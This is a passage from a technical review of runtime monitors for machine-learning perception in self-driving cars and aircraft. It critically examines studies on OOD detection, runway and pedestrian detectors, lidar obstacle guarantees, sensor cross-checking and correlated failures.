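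Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, attribute part of the pessimism about OOD detection to a strict definition of learning. Uniform learnability requires a single number of examples that is enough for every case the theory covers, while non-uniform learnability lets the number vary from case to case. Under the weaker definition, several negative results become positive, and they provide algorithms and sample sizes wherever detection is learnable. However, engineers may not know in advance how many examples their own case needs.

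The theorems therefore don't rule out a good detector for a particular application, as long as its developers can argue that the application meets the conditions. But the theorems only concern the boundary of D_ID, and a detector that learned that boundary perfectly would still miss every perception error on a familiar image.

### Three monitors on a runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared monitors on a more realistic task, finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, outlined it too inaccurately or reported a runway that was not there. They used three monitors:

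- The ODD monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether it is inside the approach cone for which the system is designed.
- The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It raises an alarm if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The model-scope monitor compares the network's activity just before its output with the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

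The table gives the results as percentages. The last column follows from the study's other figures.

| Monitors in use | Wrong but passed (of all images) | Correct but rejected (of all images) | Wrong among the passed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| ODD | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| OOD | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model scope | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| ODD and model scope | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
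| All three | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Dario and colleagues stress that the three monitors complement each other, since together they catch about half of the errors. But they reject 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting 41% at random would catch about 41% of the errors, and the monitors catch 48%. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that all three monitors pass, compared with 20.2% of images without any monitor.

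An alarm from the OOD monitor, which used only the image, was almost uninformative here. The network was wrong on about 21% of the images this monitor rejected, hardly more than its error rate on all images. It was wrong on about 38% of the images rejected by the model-scope monitor, which used the network's behaviour. The model-scope monitor was therefore much better at picking out errors, although it missed four out of five.

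In a second test, Dario and colleagues added brightness, blur, fog or noise to the images at three strengths, and the ranking reversed. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The OOD monitor caught all of these errors, while the model-scope monitor caught about one in 17. The researchers' explanation is that disturbances that affect the network also affect a monitor tied to its internal activity.

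The OOD monitor achieved this by rejecting every image. It also rejected nearly every image with the weakest noise, even though the network got 68% of those right. It did not recognise every corruption, however. With medium-strength blur like that of frosted glass, the network got 38.6% of the images wrong, and the monitor let through most of these errors (32.7% of all the blurred images).

A familiarity check can catch large changes in the image, and Dario and colleagues recommend running it before the model-scope monitor. They conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. Their OOD monitor was deliberately simple. A better one might catch the blur, but it would still miss errors on ordinary images.

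### Learning from labelled failures

If the aim is to catch errors, developers can train a monitor on errors directly. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, tried this with a classifier for speed-limit signs. They added haze and blur to 4,110 images at five strengths each, which gave 25 versions of the data set, and measured the classifier's accuracy on every version. They then sorted the versions into three levels:

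- accuracy of at least 70%, where the car may drive normally (15 versions),
- accuracy from 40% to 70%, where it should limit its speed (7 versions),
- accuracy below 40%, where automated driving should end (3 versions).

A second network learned to assign single images to these levels. It was right for 92% of held-out images, whereas always answering "drive normally" would have been right for 60%.

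This monitor improves on a familiarity check because it reacts to haze only to the extent that haze harms this particular classifier. But its labels describe versions of the data set, not individual images. At the level for normal driving, the classifier may misread up to 30% of the signs, and the monitor is not trained to pick those out. The test images also had the same 25 combinations of haze and blur as the training images, so the tests do not show that the formulas for haze and blur match the real fog, spray and grease on a lens that they are meant to represent. Vardal and colleagues say they still need to validate the method on more realistic examples.

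*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) labels each image separately. Its monitor runs beside a detector that finds people in photographs, and an image counts as unsafe if the detector misses even one person. The monitor computes one vector from the detector's internal activity and another from a description of the same image by DINO, a general-purpose vision network trained without labels. Training makes the vectors point in similar directions when the detector has found everyone and in different directions when it has missed someone. A large angle between them raises an alarm.

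Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 64.3% of the people in everyday photographs, and 84.5% of the people in those that the monitor passed.

Three common OOD methods, adapted to the same task using only safe images as examples of what is normal, did hardly better than no monitor. The detector found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the images they passed. The AUC for telling safe from unsafe images was 0.929 for the new monitor and at most 0.543 for the OOD methods. On ordinary photographs, then, the familiarity of an image barely helped predict whether the detector had missed someone.

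The advantage shrank on six kinds of unusual image, including paintings, tattoos and bad weather. With the same threshold, the share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2% on average. The best OOD method reached 32.8%, and OOD methods did better than the new monitor on sketches and handmade figures. In bad weather, the category closest to driving, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unusual images too, but its results table contradicts this.

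A learned error predictor is also a network trained on examples, so we have to ask whether its outputs are correct on familiar inputs too. Conformal calibration can guarantee its miss rate, but only for failures exchangeable with the labelled ones. The predictor's task is still easier than the perception component's, because it gives only one yes-or-no answer per image, and developers can produce its training labels by running the detector on images that people have already labelled. On everyday photographs, this was enough to make the predictor useful. Developers must still assume that failures in operation resemble the labelled ones, and the predictor's drop in performance on unusual images shows how much depends on that assumption.

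### Checking the network's internal features

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers of learned systems to monitor a system's internal representation of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether a network that locates the corners of a runway has found the features its answer should depend on.

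Their network divides an image into 256 patches and calculates 384 numbers for each. These numbers mean little individually, so the researchers rewrote each patch's numbers as a combination of at most eight of 512 recurring patterns, which they call atoms.

They sorted the atoms into content and style by where each one occurs. The training images showed runway approaches in different visual styles and came from two simulators and two collections of satellite images. An atom that is about equally common in all four sources counts as content, and one concentrated in some of them counts as style. The content atoms they inspected responded to features such as threshold markings and the edges of the tarmac, and the style atoms to features such as the textures of a particular simulator. In the network's last step, which calculates the corner positions, 82% of the weight was on content atoms.

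The monitor checks which atoms are present in a new image. It raises an alarm by default, and each atom on its list can only increase its confidence. With a list of 34 atoms, 78% of them content atoms, it reached an AUC of 0.96. A safety reviewer can inspect the list, which is hardly possible for an ordinary network. Valentin and colleagues call an image without the necessary atoms "out-of-model-scope". Guérin and colleagues use the same term for an image on which the network's answer is wrong.

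The 0.96 comes from a test of distinguishing image sections that contained the runway from sections cut so that all four runway corners lay outside. The test did not cover separating accurate corner estimates from inaccurate ones. According to Valentin and colleagues, an error of more than two pixels can make the aircraft's calculated position wrong by hundreds of metres. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels and its mean error 4.4, so the runway can be clearly visible while the estimate is too inaccurate to use.

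Their results also provide no evidence that relying on the right features makes the estimates accurate. A second network, which they trained from scratch, placed 80% of its weight on content atoms, almost the same share as the first, and had a median error of 3.2 pixels.

Which atoms count as content also depends on the four image sources. Valentin and colleagues point out that if all four show only clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies would count as content. They list several steps still needed for certification, including a formal specification of which atoms should count as content for a given task. To write it, engineers would have to state which features of an image make it a picture of a runway.

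## Can a monitor check a simpler property than perception accuracy?

The monitors in the previous sections all check whether perception is right. Safety usually requires less than that. In the braking example, the car only has to start braking before 33.3 m remain. If engineers can find a property that is sufficient for safety and that sensors can observe directly, they no longer need to define correct perception. They still have to specify the new property, but that is a smaller task.

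### Assumptions a car can check

Seshia and colleagues call the search for such properties introspective environment modelling. Verification normally starts from a model of the system's surroundings, but nobody can list everything that may appear in a city street or predict how it will all behave. They propose starting from the system and working out the assumptions about the environment under which it is safe. These assumptions must be sufficient for the proof and checkable while the system runs. Ideally they would also be as weak as possible, so that they do not rule out situations the system could handle. Seshia and colleagues accept that these aims can conflict, and that engineers may have to settle for a stronger assumption because it is easier to check.

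In the braking example, the assumption that perception never overestimates the distance by more than 6.7 m is sufficient, but the car cannot check it. The car can instead check that its lidar detects nothing within 40 m in its lane. This condition is more restrictive in one respect, because a drifting plastic bag violates it even though the car could safely hit the bag.

Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, states the problem formally. Let Φ* be the real requirement, for example that the car never touches any object. The car cannot check Φ*, because it does not know about every object. Engineers therefore choose a requirement Φ that covers only objects the sensors detect, over a short period. They then look for an assumption Ψ about the car's own state, sensor readings and commands that guarantees Φ. The safety argument runs

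Ψ ⇒ Φ ⇒ Φ*.

Engineers can prove the first step on a model of the car. The second step depends on a sensor model, which describes the readings the sensors can produce, and the claim about the truth is now part of that model. If the lidar misses an object, the car can satisfy Φ and still hit it.

Seshia's example is a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s past a line of five slow cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. He assumes a lidar that covers the whole scene and measures positions and speeds perfectly. With a braking distance of 40 m and a stopping time of 2 seconds, he concludes that the self-driving car is safe if the nearest car moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next one at less than 0.5 m/s. The other three are beyond the braking distance, so their sideways speed does not matter yet. The self-driving car rechecks these limits every few milliseconds and does not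 need to identify the types of vehicle or their drivers' intentions.

The numbers are rough, because a car that brakes evenly from 20 m/s over 40 m takes 4 seconds to stop, not 2. A neighbour near the end of that distance has longer to drift into its path, so the limit should be lower. A more basic problem is that the monitor measures how fast the neighbours are moving sideways now, but the proof depends on a limit on their speed until the car has stopped. A driver who is keeping to the lane can swerve a moment later, when the self-driving car is already too close. Seshia requires that the assumption fail early enough for the system to respond, but the example does not establish this. Engineers could add a limit on how quickly a car can start moving sideways, which depends on tyres and steering, but people on foot can change direction much faster.

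Seshia also describes an algorithm that generates assumptions automatically. The example is a small model in which cars move between squares on a grid and one car has to follow another. A third car may block the following car's view and path, and the controller must then hand over to the human driver early enough for the driver to react. Real traffic has far more possible states than this grid.

### What a taxiing aircraft's network must get right

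*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives the assumption for a perception network. Its case study is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35° of its direction.

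Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the camera and the network out of the proof and model only the controller and the aircraft's movement. The coarsest version of this model has three positions (left, right and centre, which means within 2.7 m of the line) and three headings (turned left, turned right and straight, which means within about 11.7°). The controller can steer left, steer right or go straight. With perfect perception, the modelled aircraft never breaks the rules. The researchers then allow the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm works backwards from every state in which the aircraft has broken a rule and excludes the estimates that lead there. The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption. The modelled aircraft is guaranteed to be safe if and only if the network produces only these sequences.

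This requirement differs a lot from accuracy. Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and turned right, so it must steer left immediately. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller steer left, and all three are acceptable. If the aircraft is really 7 m to the right at an angle of 30°, an estimate of 0 m and 12° is good enough. But if it is 3 m to the right at 12°, an estimate of 2.6 m and 11° counts as "centre, straight". The controller then goes straight on, and the modelled aircraft leaves the taxiway. A large error can be harmless and a tiny one dangerous, which a single error bound ε cannot express. (The tiny error is dangerous only because the model is so coarse, since a real aircraft would have more time to correct its course.)

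Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using such conditions to train and test the network, because the true position is known for the training images. An industry partner already uses them to help work out the network's requirements. For these purposes, the paper clearly supports the defenders, since it replaces "estimate the position correctly" with a weaker condition that a program derives from the safety rule.

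### What the output-only monitor guarantees

The true position is unavailable during operation, so Păsăreanu and colleagues generate another assumption that refers only to the network's estimates. Leaving out the true position generally makes an assumption more restrictive, and for some systems no such assumption exists. One does exist for TaxiNet, and its monitor is small. With three positions, the monitor has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 positions, the monitor has 301 states, and a laptop generates it in 82 seconds.

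The monitor begins in the state for "centre, straight", because the model assumes that the aircraft starts there. If an estimate makes the controller steer right, the monitor moves to the state for "right, turned right", where the modelled aircraft would now be. In this state it accepts only estimates that make the controller steer left, and otherwise aborts. Its seven states correspond to the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The monitor therefore tracks the aircraft's position by dead reckoning, using only the starting point and the commands since then, not what the camera shows.

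The guarantee is that the aircraft stays within its limits, however wrong the network is, as long as three conditions hold:

- The aircraft starts on the centre line and points along it.
- It responds to every command exactly as the model predicts.
- Aborting is safe.

The guarantee holds at night, in fog and under deliberate attack, because it does not depend on the images. But the monitor does not check for perception errors directly. If the network gets stuck reporting "centre, straight" for every image, the monitor keeps accepting this, because the modelled aircraft stays on the line when it goes straight. A real aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s and at 5° to the line, which the model counts as straight, would move sideways at 0.44 m/s and cross the 8 m limit after about 18 seconds without an alarm.

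Engineers could add wind and uneven ground to the model, but the monitor would then have to allow for every position the aircraft might have drifted to, and would eventually have to reject every estimate. If the aircraft moved predictably enough for dead reckoning to stay accurate, the controller could steer by it too and would not need the camera. This is close to the dilemma that Jha and colleagues describe for monitors with their own world model.

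The monitor also stops the aircraft very often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and calculated that the probability of the monitor aborting approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. According to the error rates in their appendix, the network reports a turn about a third of the time when the aircraft points straight ahead. A calculation with these rates and the three-position model gives an average of about 15 estimates before the monitor aborts. A finer model might reject fewer harmless estimates, but they did not test this.

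The output-only monitor therefore gives the defenders limited help. It replaces a claim about images with a claim about the starting position and the aircraft's movement. Engineers can test the new claim with ordinary measurements, but it is plausible for a few seconds, not for a whole taxi route. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that other sensors may sometimes supply the true position. The monitor could then use the first assumption, and its guarantee would be as good as those sensors.

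### Is anything solid in the way?

A monitor meant to prevent collisions may be able to use a simpler check that still takes the surroundings into account. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes of partly or fully automated cars that have public investigation reports. In three of them, the system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. The fourth was the Uber crash, in which the system's classifications kept changing.

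Bansal and colleagues argue that a car can avoid an obstacle without knowing what it is. The car has to stay out of the combined area that all obstacles occupy, which is the same whatever their labels. An obstacle's exact height is also irrelevant, unless the car can pass underneath. The remaining requirements are that the detector must not overestimate the distance to the obstacle by more than a fixed amount, and that the car must not cross a line on the road.

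They then analysed an algorithm called Depth Clustering, which uses no machine learning. A rotating lidar on the car's roof sends out a stack of laser beams at different angles, so each direction produces a column of measured points, from the road near the car up to distant objects. The algorithm goes up each column and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. If the slope changes by more than 10° at a point, the algorithm marks that point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle.

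Suppose the lidar is 2.18 m above the road and three neighbouring beams point 3.3°, 3.0° and 2.7° downwards. A box with a vertical front stands 40 m away. The lowest beam hits the road at 37.9 m, the next hits the box 9 cm above the road, and the third is 30 cm above the road when it reaches the box's distance. If the box is 20 cm tall, the third beam passes over it. The slope between the first two points is about 2°, so the algorithm classifies the box as road. If the box is 35 cm tall, the third beam hits it directly above the second. The slope rises from about 2° to 90°, and the algorithm detects the box.

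Bansal and colleagues prove that this works in general. If two beams hit a vertical surface, the slope rises to 90° in two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more, well above the threshold. If only one beam hits it, the algorithm detects the obstacle exactly when the first step exceeds 10°. They extend the theorem to sloping surfaces, changes in the slope of the road, and obstacles that begin above the ground, such as the body of a car. They also calculate how the slopes change with small errors in the measured distances. For a 64-beam lidar like the one on Waymo's self-driving cars, the minimum detectable height is below 0.5 m throughout the sensor's 75 m range.

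The theorem holds under conditions that engineers can state in physical terms:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range must send back a measurable reflection. Rain, fog, dust and smoke can prevent this, and so can surfaces that are transparent, very dark or very shiny.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 10 cm at 40 m and 17 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. On the Waymo car, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 m, so other sensors have to cover that area.
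- The obstacle's surface must be steeper than the 10° threshold.

The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The full algorithm then filters out noise and groups points into objects, and Bansal and colleagues have not proved that these steps never discard a real obstacle.

A statement such as "detects every solid object at least 0.5 m tall within 75 m" is a specification, though it needs the conditions above. Someone still has to decide which objects a car must avoid, and Bansal and colleagues leave the minimum height to safety regulations. But a regulator can set a height in centimetres, whereas nobody has written a comparable definition of a pedestrian in an image.

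### Recorded and simulated drives

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public collection of Waymo recordings. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled objects that posed a collision risk. The algorithm detected 7,402 of them, according to an automatic comparison with the labels. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had not missed any of them. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in 10 cases the algorithm had split one vehicle into two parts.

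This evidence is encouraging but limited. If the 7,565 cases were independent, the 3/n rule would put the miss rate below 0.04%. But there are far fewer independent cases, because the recordings show the same objects in many consecutive frames. All ten detections of the split vehicle, for example, came from consecutive frames. The researchers judged the disputed cases themselves, and the test included no rain or fog, where the theorem's first condition may fail. The test also did not measure how often the algorithm reports an obstacle that is not there.

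*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a guard around the same algorithm. Baidu's Apollo, a full driving system, drives the car and uses neural networks for perception. The guard checks whether Apollo has detected each obstacle that the lidar algorithm finds. If Apollo has missed one that the car could hit before it can stop, the guard brakes.

To stop in time, the car needs a distance of vL + v²/2a, where v is its speed, L the delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. If D is the distance at which the algorithm is certain to detect the obstacle, less a safety margin, the highest safe speed is

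v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Bansal and colleagues prove that below this speed the car never hits a stationary obstacle of the required height that Apollo has missed, provided the conditions for detection hold. With a = 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, they calculate a limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for the back of a parked car. The simulated lidar has a range of 100 m, but at this limit detection is guaranteed only within about 21 m. The lidar has half as many beams as Waymo's, spread over about twice the angle. The guard's worst measured computing time was 0.048 seconds, longer than the assumed delay, but using that time lowers the limit only to 17.4 m/s.

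They tested the guard in 2,400 simulated runs towards a parked car, from distances of 10 to 100 m and at speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. In a third of the runs, they deleted the car from Apollo's list of detected objects. Below the speed limit, the guard did exactly as well as a car that braked fully from the start. Above the limit, it had more collisions. These runs show that the guard's logic and timing work, but they are weak evidence about the sensing, because the researchers introduced the fault in the software and the simulated lidar worked normally. A separate run without faults, past an obstacle in the next lane, showed some extra braking with little effect on speed, but a single run cannot establish how often the guard would brake unnecessarily in real traffic.

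### The guard in the braking example

Suppose the car from the braking example has such a guard and a 64-beam lidar, and takes 0.15 seconds to go from a lidar scan to full braking. At 20 m/s the car covers 3 m in that time and then needs 33.3 m to stop, so the guard must act before the true distance falls below 36.3 m. Bansal and colleagues allow for the lidar overestimating distance by up to 10 cm plus 5% of the distance. The guard therefore brakes when the lidar measures 38.2 m or less to any solid object in the car's path.

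If the camera network overestimates the distance by 10 m, the controller brakes too late, but the guard brakes in time. If the network is accurate, the controller starts braking at 40 m anyway, so the guard changes nothing. The safety argument no longer depends on the camera. It replaces the assumption about 6.7 m with assumptions about lidar reflections, the obstacle's height and width, and the brakes.

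Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, 75 m becomes 7.5 m, and the car may drive at only 8.6 m/s (31 km/h). In dense fog the range falls to 0.75 m, so no beam reaches the road ahead of the car and the theorem does not apply at any speed. The guard also has to know the current range, which they leave to other methods. This brings back some of the difficulty of recognising conditions, but the lidar itself may provide useful evidence. A guard could slow the car whenever beams aimed at the road 40 m ahead stop returning, without anyone having to define fog. A wet road might have the same effect on the beams, and the car would then slow down unnecessarily.

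Many hazards remain outside the guarantee. A plank 10 cm high can be below the minimum height at the distance where the car would have to brake. The theorem is about objects standing above the ground, so it does not cover a hole in the road. Spray from a truck can reflect the beams early, which makes the guard brake unnecessarily, or absorb them, which hides what is behind the spray. The proof also assumes that nobody sends false laser signals to the lidar and that data reach the guard without loss or delay. Engineers can list these gaps, unlike a network's unknown errors, and then test each one or exclude it from the design conditions.

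### Which tasks have a simpler property

Bansal and colleagues prove their guarantee only for stationary obstacles and note that it extends to those moving away. In these cases the danger depends on an object's position, which a sensor can measure directly. The same is true for a drone that must stay inside a geofence and, usually, for a car that must keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Overestimating the danger is also harmless in these tasks, so engineers can add a margin and accept somewhat earlier braking.

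Reading a traffic light has no simpler property for a monitor to check. The traffic light has the same shape and position whether it shows red or green, and the difference lies in what the signal means to drivers. A car that runs a red light may have nothing solid in its path until another car enters the junction, and then it may be too late to stop. Treating every light as red would be safe, but the car would never cross the junction. The traffic light could send its state by radio for a simple program to check, but this changes the road rather than the monitor. A police officer's hand signals are harder still, because a gesture can't be fitted with a transmitter. Seshia and colleagues think specifying a learned component may be impossible when its task amounts to a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human.

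Yielding to a person who is about to cross lies between these cases. A lidar can detect that something stands at the kerb, but the danger depends on what the person does next. Engineers can avoid predicting this by assuming the worst, that the person may step out at any moment. Someone standing 2 m from the car's path and walking at 1.4 m/s can reach it in 1.4 seconds. Even with no reaction delay, a car braking at 6 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is travelling at about 31 km/h (8.6 m/s) or less. If the person stands 1 m away, the limit is about 15 km/h.

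This rule needs no definition of a pedestrian, and a monitor could check it with a lidar and a speedometer. But the monitor cannot distinguish people from lamp posts, parked cars and rubbish bins, so the rule applies to all of them, and the car would have to crawl on most city streets. To slow down for people but pass lamp posts at 50 km/h, the car has to tell them apart, which is the recognition task that engineers could not specify.

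## Do monitors and the perception they check fail on the same scenes?

Suppose a perception network is wrong on 1% of scenes and its monitor also fails on 1%. The monitor catches 99% of the network's errors if the two sets of scenes are independent, and none if they are identical. The lidar guard from the braking example can overlook a low plank, but this matters only when the camera network overlooks it too. Engineers therefore need to know how far the failures overlap, which they cannot learn by testing each component separately.

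### Comparing modules with one another

Engineers can program a monitor that compares the obstacles reported by camera, lidar and radar without defining what a car looks like.

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, took the mathematics for such comparisons from research, begun in the late 1960s, on computers whose many processors test one another. In that research, a graph represents each processor as a node and each test as an arrow from the tester to the tested processor. A working processor always gives the right verdict, while a faulty one may give any verdict.

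Five processors are arranged in a ring, and each tests the next. In one case, processor 5 rates processor 1 as faulty, 1 rates 2 as faulty, and the other three tests pass. If at most one processor is faulty, it must be 1, so its rating of 2 can't be trusted. If up to two may be faulty, 1 is still faulty, but the results don't show whether 2 is too.

A theorem gives the largest number of faults that the tests can always identify. With n modules, engineers can identify every set of up to t faulty ones, whatever the test results, if and only if:

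- there are at least 2t + 1 modules, so the faulty ones are always a minority,
- at least t other modules test each module,
- for every p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

In the ring, five modules would be enough for t = 2, but each has only one tester, so t is 1.

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) developed this into a method for perception software, whose modules produce different kinds of output. They list the ways each module and output can fail and link every test to the failures it might reveal. One of their algorithms then searches for the smallest set of failures that explains all the test results.

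The explanation with the fewest faults can be wrong. Suppose the camera and the lidar both miss a pedestrian and the radar detects her. The camera and lidar agree, and both comparisons with the radar fail. A single fault, a ghost object in the radar data, would explain this, so the algorithm identifies the only correct sensor as the faulty one. Three modules that all test one another are enough to identify one fault, but here there are two. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds only up to a limit on how many modules fail at once, and engineers have to justify that limit with evidence about the modules.

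A car can brake without knowing which module is wrong. If it brakes after any disagreement, it misses an error only when all its modules make the same mistake, but it also brakes whenever one of them reports an object that is not there.

### The experiments with Apollo

In their 2022 paper, Antonante and colleagues tested these ideas on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator that supplies the ground truth. They monitored the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the module that merges their results. Their 18 tests compared each of the six pairs of outputs on the number of obstacles, their positions (to within 2.5 m) and their types.

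The number of faults these tests can identify depends on how reliable the tests are. If a comparison always fails when either output is wrong, engineers can identify up to five simultaneous faults. The number falls to three if a comparison may pass when both outputs are wrong, and to zero if it may pass whenever anything is wrong. Antonante and colleagues point out that two classifiers trained on similar data can give the same wrong label, and that comparing their outputs does not reveal the error. For the version of their method that searches for the smallest explanation, they assumed the least reliable kind of test, so the theorem gave no guarantee in their experiments.

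The tests ran every 0.3 seconds in ten difficult scenarios, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian hidden behind a parked one. The best method learned from labelled data how often each test misses a fault or raises a false alarm, and then calculated the most likely set of faults. It correctly classified 96.7% of the possible output failures as present or absent, compared with 89.1% for a simple rule that treats every output in a failed test as faulty.

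These percentages also count correct "no fault" verdicts. The best method found only about 67% of the faults, and about 85% of the faults it reported were real. For the easier question of whether any output was wrong, raising an alarm after any failed test was slightly more accurate than the elaborate method (89.1% against 88.5%).

In an additional scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. For a few metres the camera and the lidar both missed it, so all the comparisons passed and the alarm stopped. It resumed when the radar detected the deer again.

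Over ten repetitions in different light and weather, there were no false alarms, and the first alarm came on average 7.54 seconds before the collision. An early alarm was possible because the deer was in the radar's field of view. If the deer had first appeared where only the camera and lidar had coverage, the comparisons would have given no warning until the radar detected it.

### Predicting the next sensor reading

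Jha and colleagues propose predictive checking, which compares each sensor reading with a forecast from the system's own world model. The model can hold several explanations at once. If the system is unsure whether an object is a bicycle or a pedestrian, it forecasts that a bicycle would move along the road and a pedestrian across it, and favours the explanation whose forecast turns out to be closer.

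This method can expose an object that the detector does not recognise. On 1 June 2020, a Tesla in Taiwan crashed into an overturned truck. Suppose such a truck hides several vehicles further down the road that are already in a car's world model. They vanish from the sensor readings, although the model predicted they would still be there. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a system could respond by adding an undetected vehicle to its model and changing lanes.

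Their example of a failure is a system that cannot see white trucks against clouds, a variant of the blindness to red cars that Jha and colleagues describe. On an empty road, there is no other vehicle whose disappearance would reveal the truck. Comparing readings with forecasts cannot detect the error here, because both depend on the same faulty interpretation of the images.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect that suitable testing will find many such blind spots and that using different kinds of sensor will reduce them further. Radar could detect the truck and contradict the forecast. But Jha and colleagues suggest that when only one sensor, or a group of similar ones, contradicts the model, the system can treat this as a temporary glitch and ignore the sensor for a while. To that system, a radar that correctly detects the white truck would look the same as one confused by reflections. Jha and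 colleagues reserve stronger responses for errors that persist for more than a few frames or affect several sensors. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m during every frame the system waits.

Jha and colleagues accept that different programs interpreting the same images may fail together. They consider it plausible that different kinds of sensor fail independently, and they rely on this independence in their assurance argument when they use one sensor to correct another.

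### The mathematics of shared difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee, and later Littlewood and Miller, explained why systems that separate teams develop without any contact can still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a system fails on scene x, if a team picked at random developed it with a given method. Once the scene is fixed, the two teams' mistakes are independent, so both systems fail with probability θ_A(x)·θ_B(x). Averaging over all scenes gives

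P(both fail) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where p_A and p_B are the average failure rates. The covariance is positive if the same scenes tend to be hard for both systems.

Suppose each system fails with probability 0.1 on the same 1% of scenes and with probability 0.0001 on the rest. Each system then fails on about 0.11% of scenes. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 0.00012% of scenes. Instead, both fail on about 0.01%, roughly 80 times as many. A failure of the first system is strong evidence that the scene is hard, since about 91% of its failures occur on the hard 1%.

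Testing each system separately cannot distinguish this case from much better or worse ones. In every row of the following table, each system fails on 0.11% of scenes.

| How the hard scenes overlap | Both fail | Share of one system's errors that the other avoids |
|---|---|---|
| The same 0.1% of scenes always defeat both | 0.1% | 9% |
| The same 1% of scenes defeat each with probability 0.1 | 0.01% | 91% |
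| Failures are independent | 0.00012% | 99.9% |
| A different 1% of scenes is hard for each system | 0.00002% | 99.98% |

The last row is Littlewood and Miller's contribution. If teams use different methods, the covariance can be negative, and the pair then fails together less often than independence predicts. A camera that struggles in low sun and a radar that struggles near metal bridges might come close to this. But dense fog can make a camera and a lidar fail at the same time, even though they work differently.

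A second system can greatly reduce undetected errors even when it struggles with the same scenes as the first. In the second row, it reduces them from 0.11% to 0.01% of scenes, a factor of 11. Engineers who multiply the two failure rates wrongly claim a factor of about 900.

### Evidence from software and from runways

The best-known experiment on this question tested conventional software. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran them on a million test cases. The individual versions were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

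These results are often used to argue against building diverse systems. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider this unfair because Knight and Leveson also found that diversity can bring considerable benefits on average. They add that Airbus aircraft have used diverse flight-control software for many years, apparently without a critical failure where the software was diverse. However, an average benefit does not show how much a particular pair of systems gains.

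Littlewood and Rushby also mention an accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. A poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data caused it, and the algorithm had no diverse backup. Running several diverse programs helps little if they all receive data from one faulty sensor-processing step.

In the runway study by Dario and colleagues (2026), the three monitors each missed 77% to 80% of the network's errors. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, if these misses had been independent, wrong results would have passed all three monitors on 10.0% of images. The measured figure was 10.5%. On ordinary images, then, the monitors' misses overlapped little more than chance predicts, and the combination was poor mainly because each monitor was weak. Under strong noise, however, the network and the monitor tied to its internal activity failed together.

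Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could demonstrate independence at the level safety requires. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if they were independent. By the 3/n rule, supporting this figure directly would take 300 million demands without a joint failure. More testing would not exhaust the hard cases either, because strange new ones keep turning up. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her under a Cruise self-driving car, and Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any training set would have contained such a scene.

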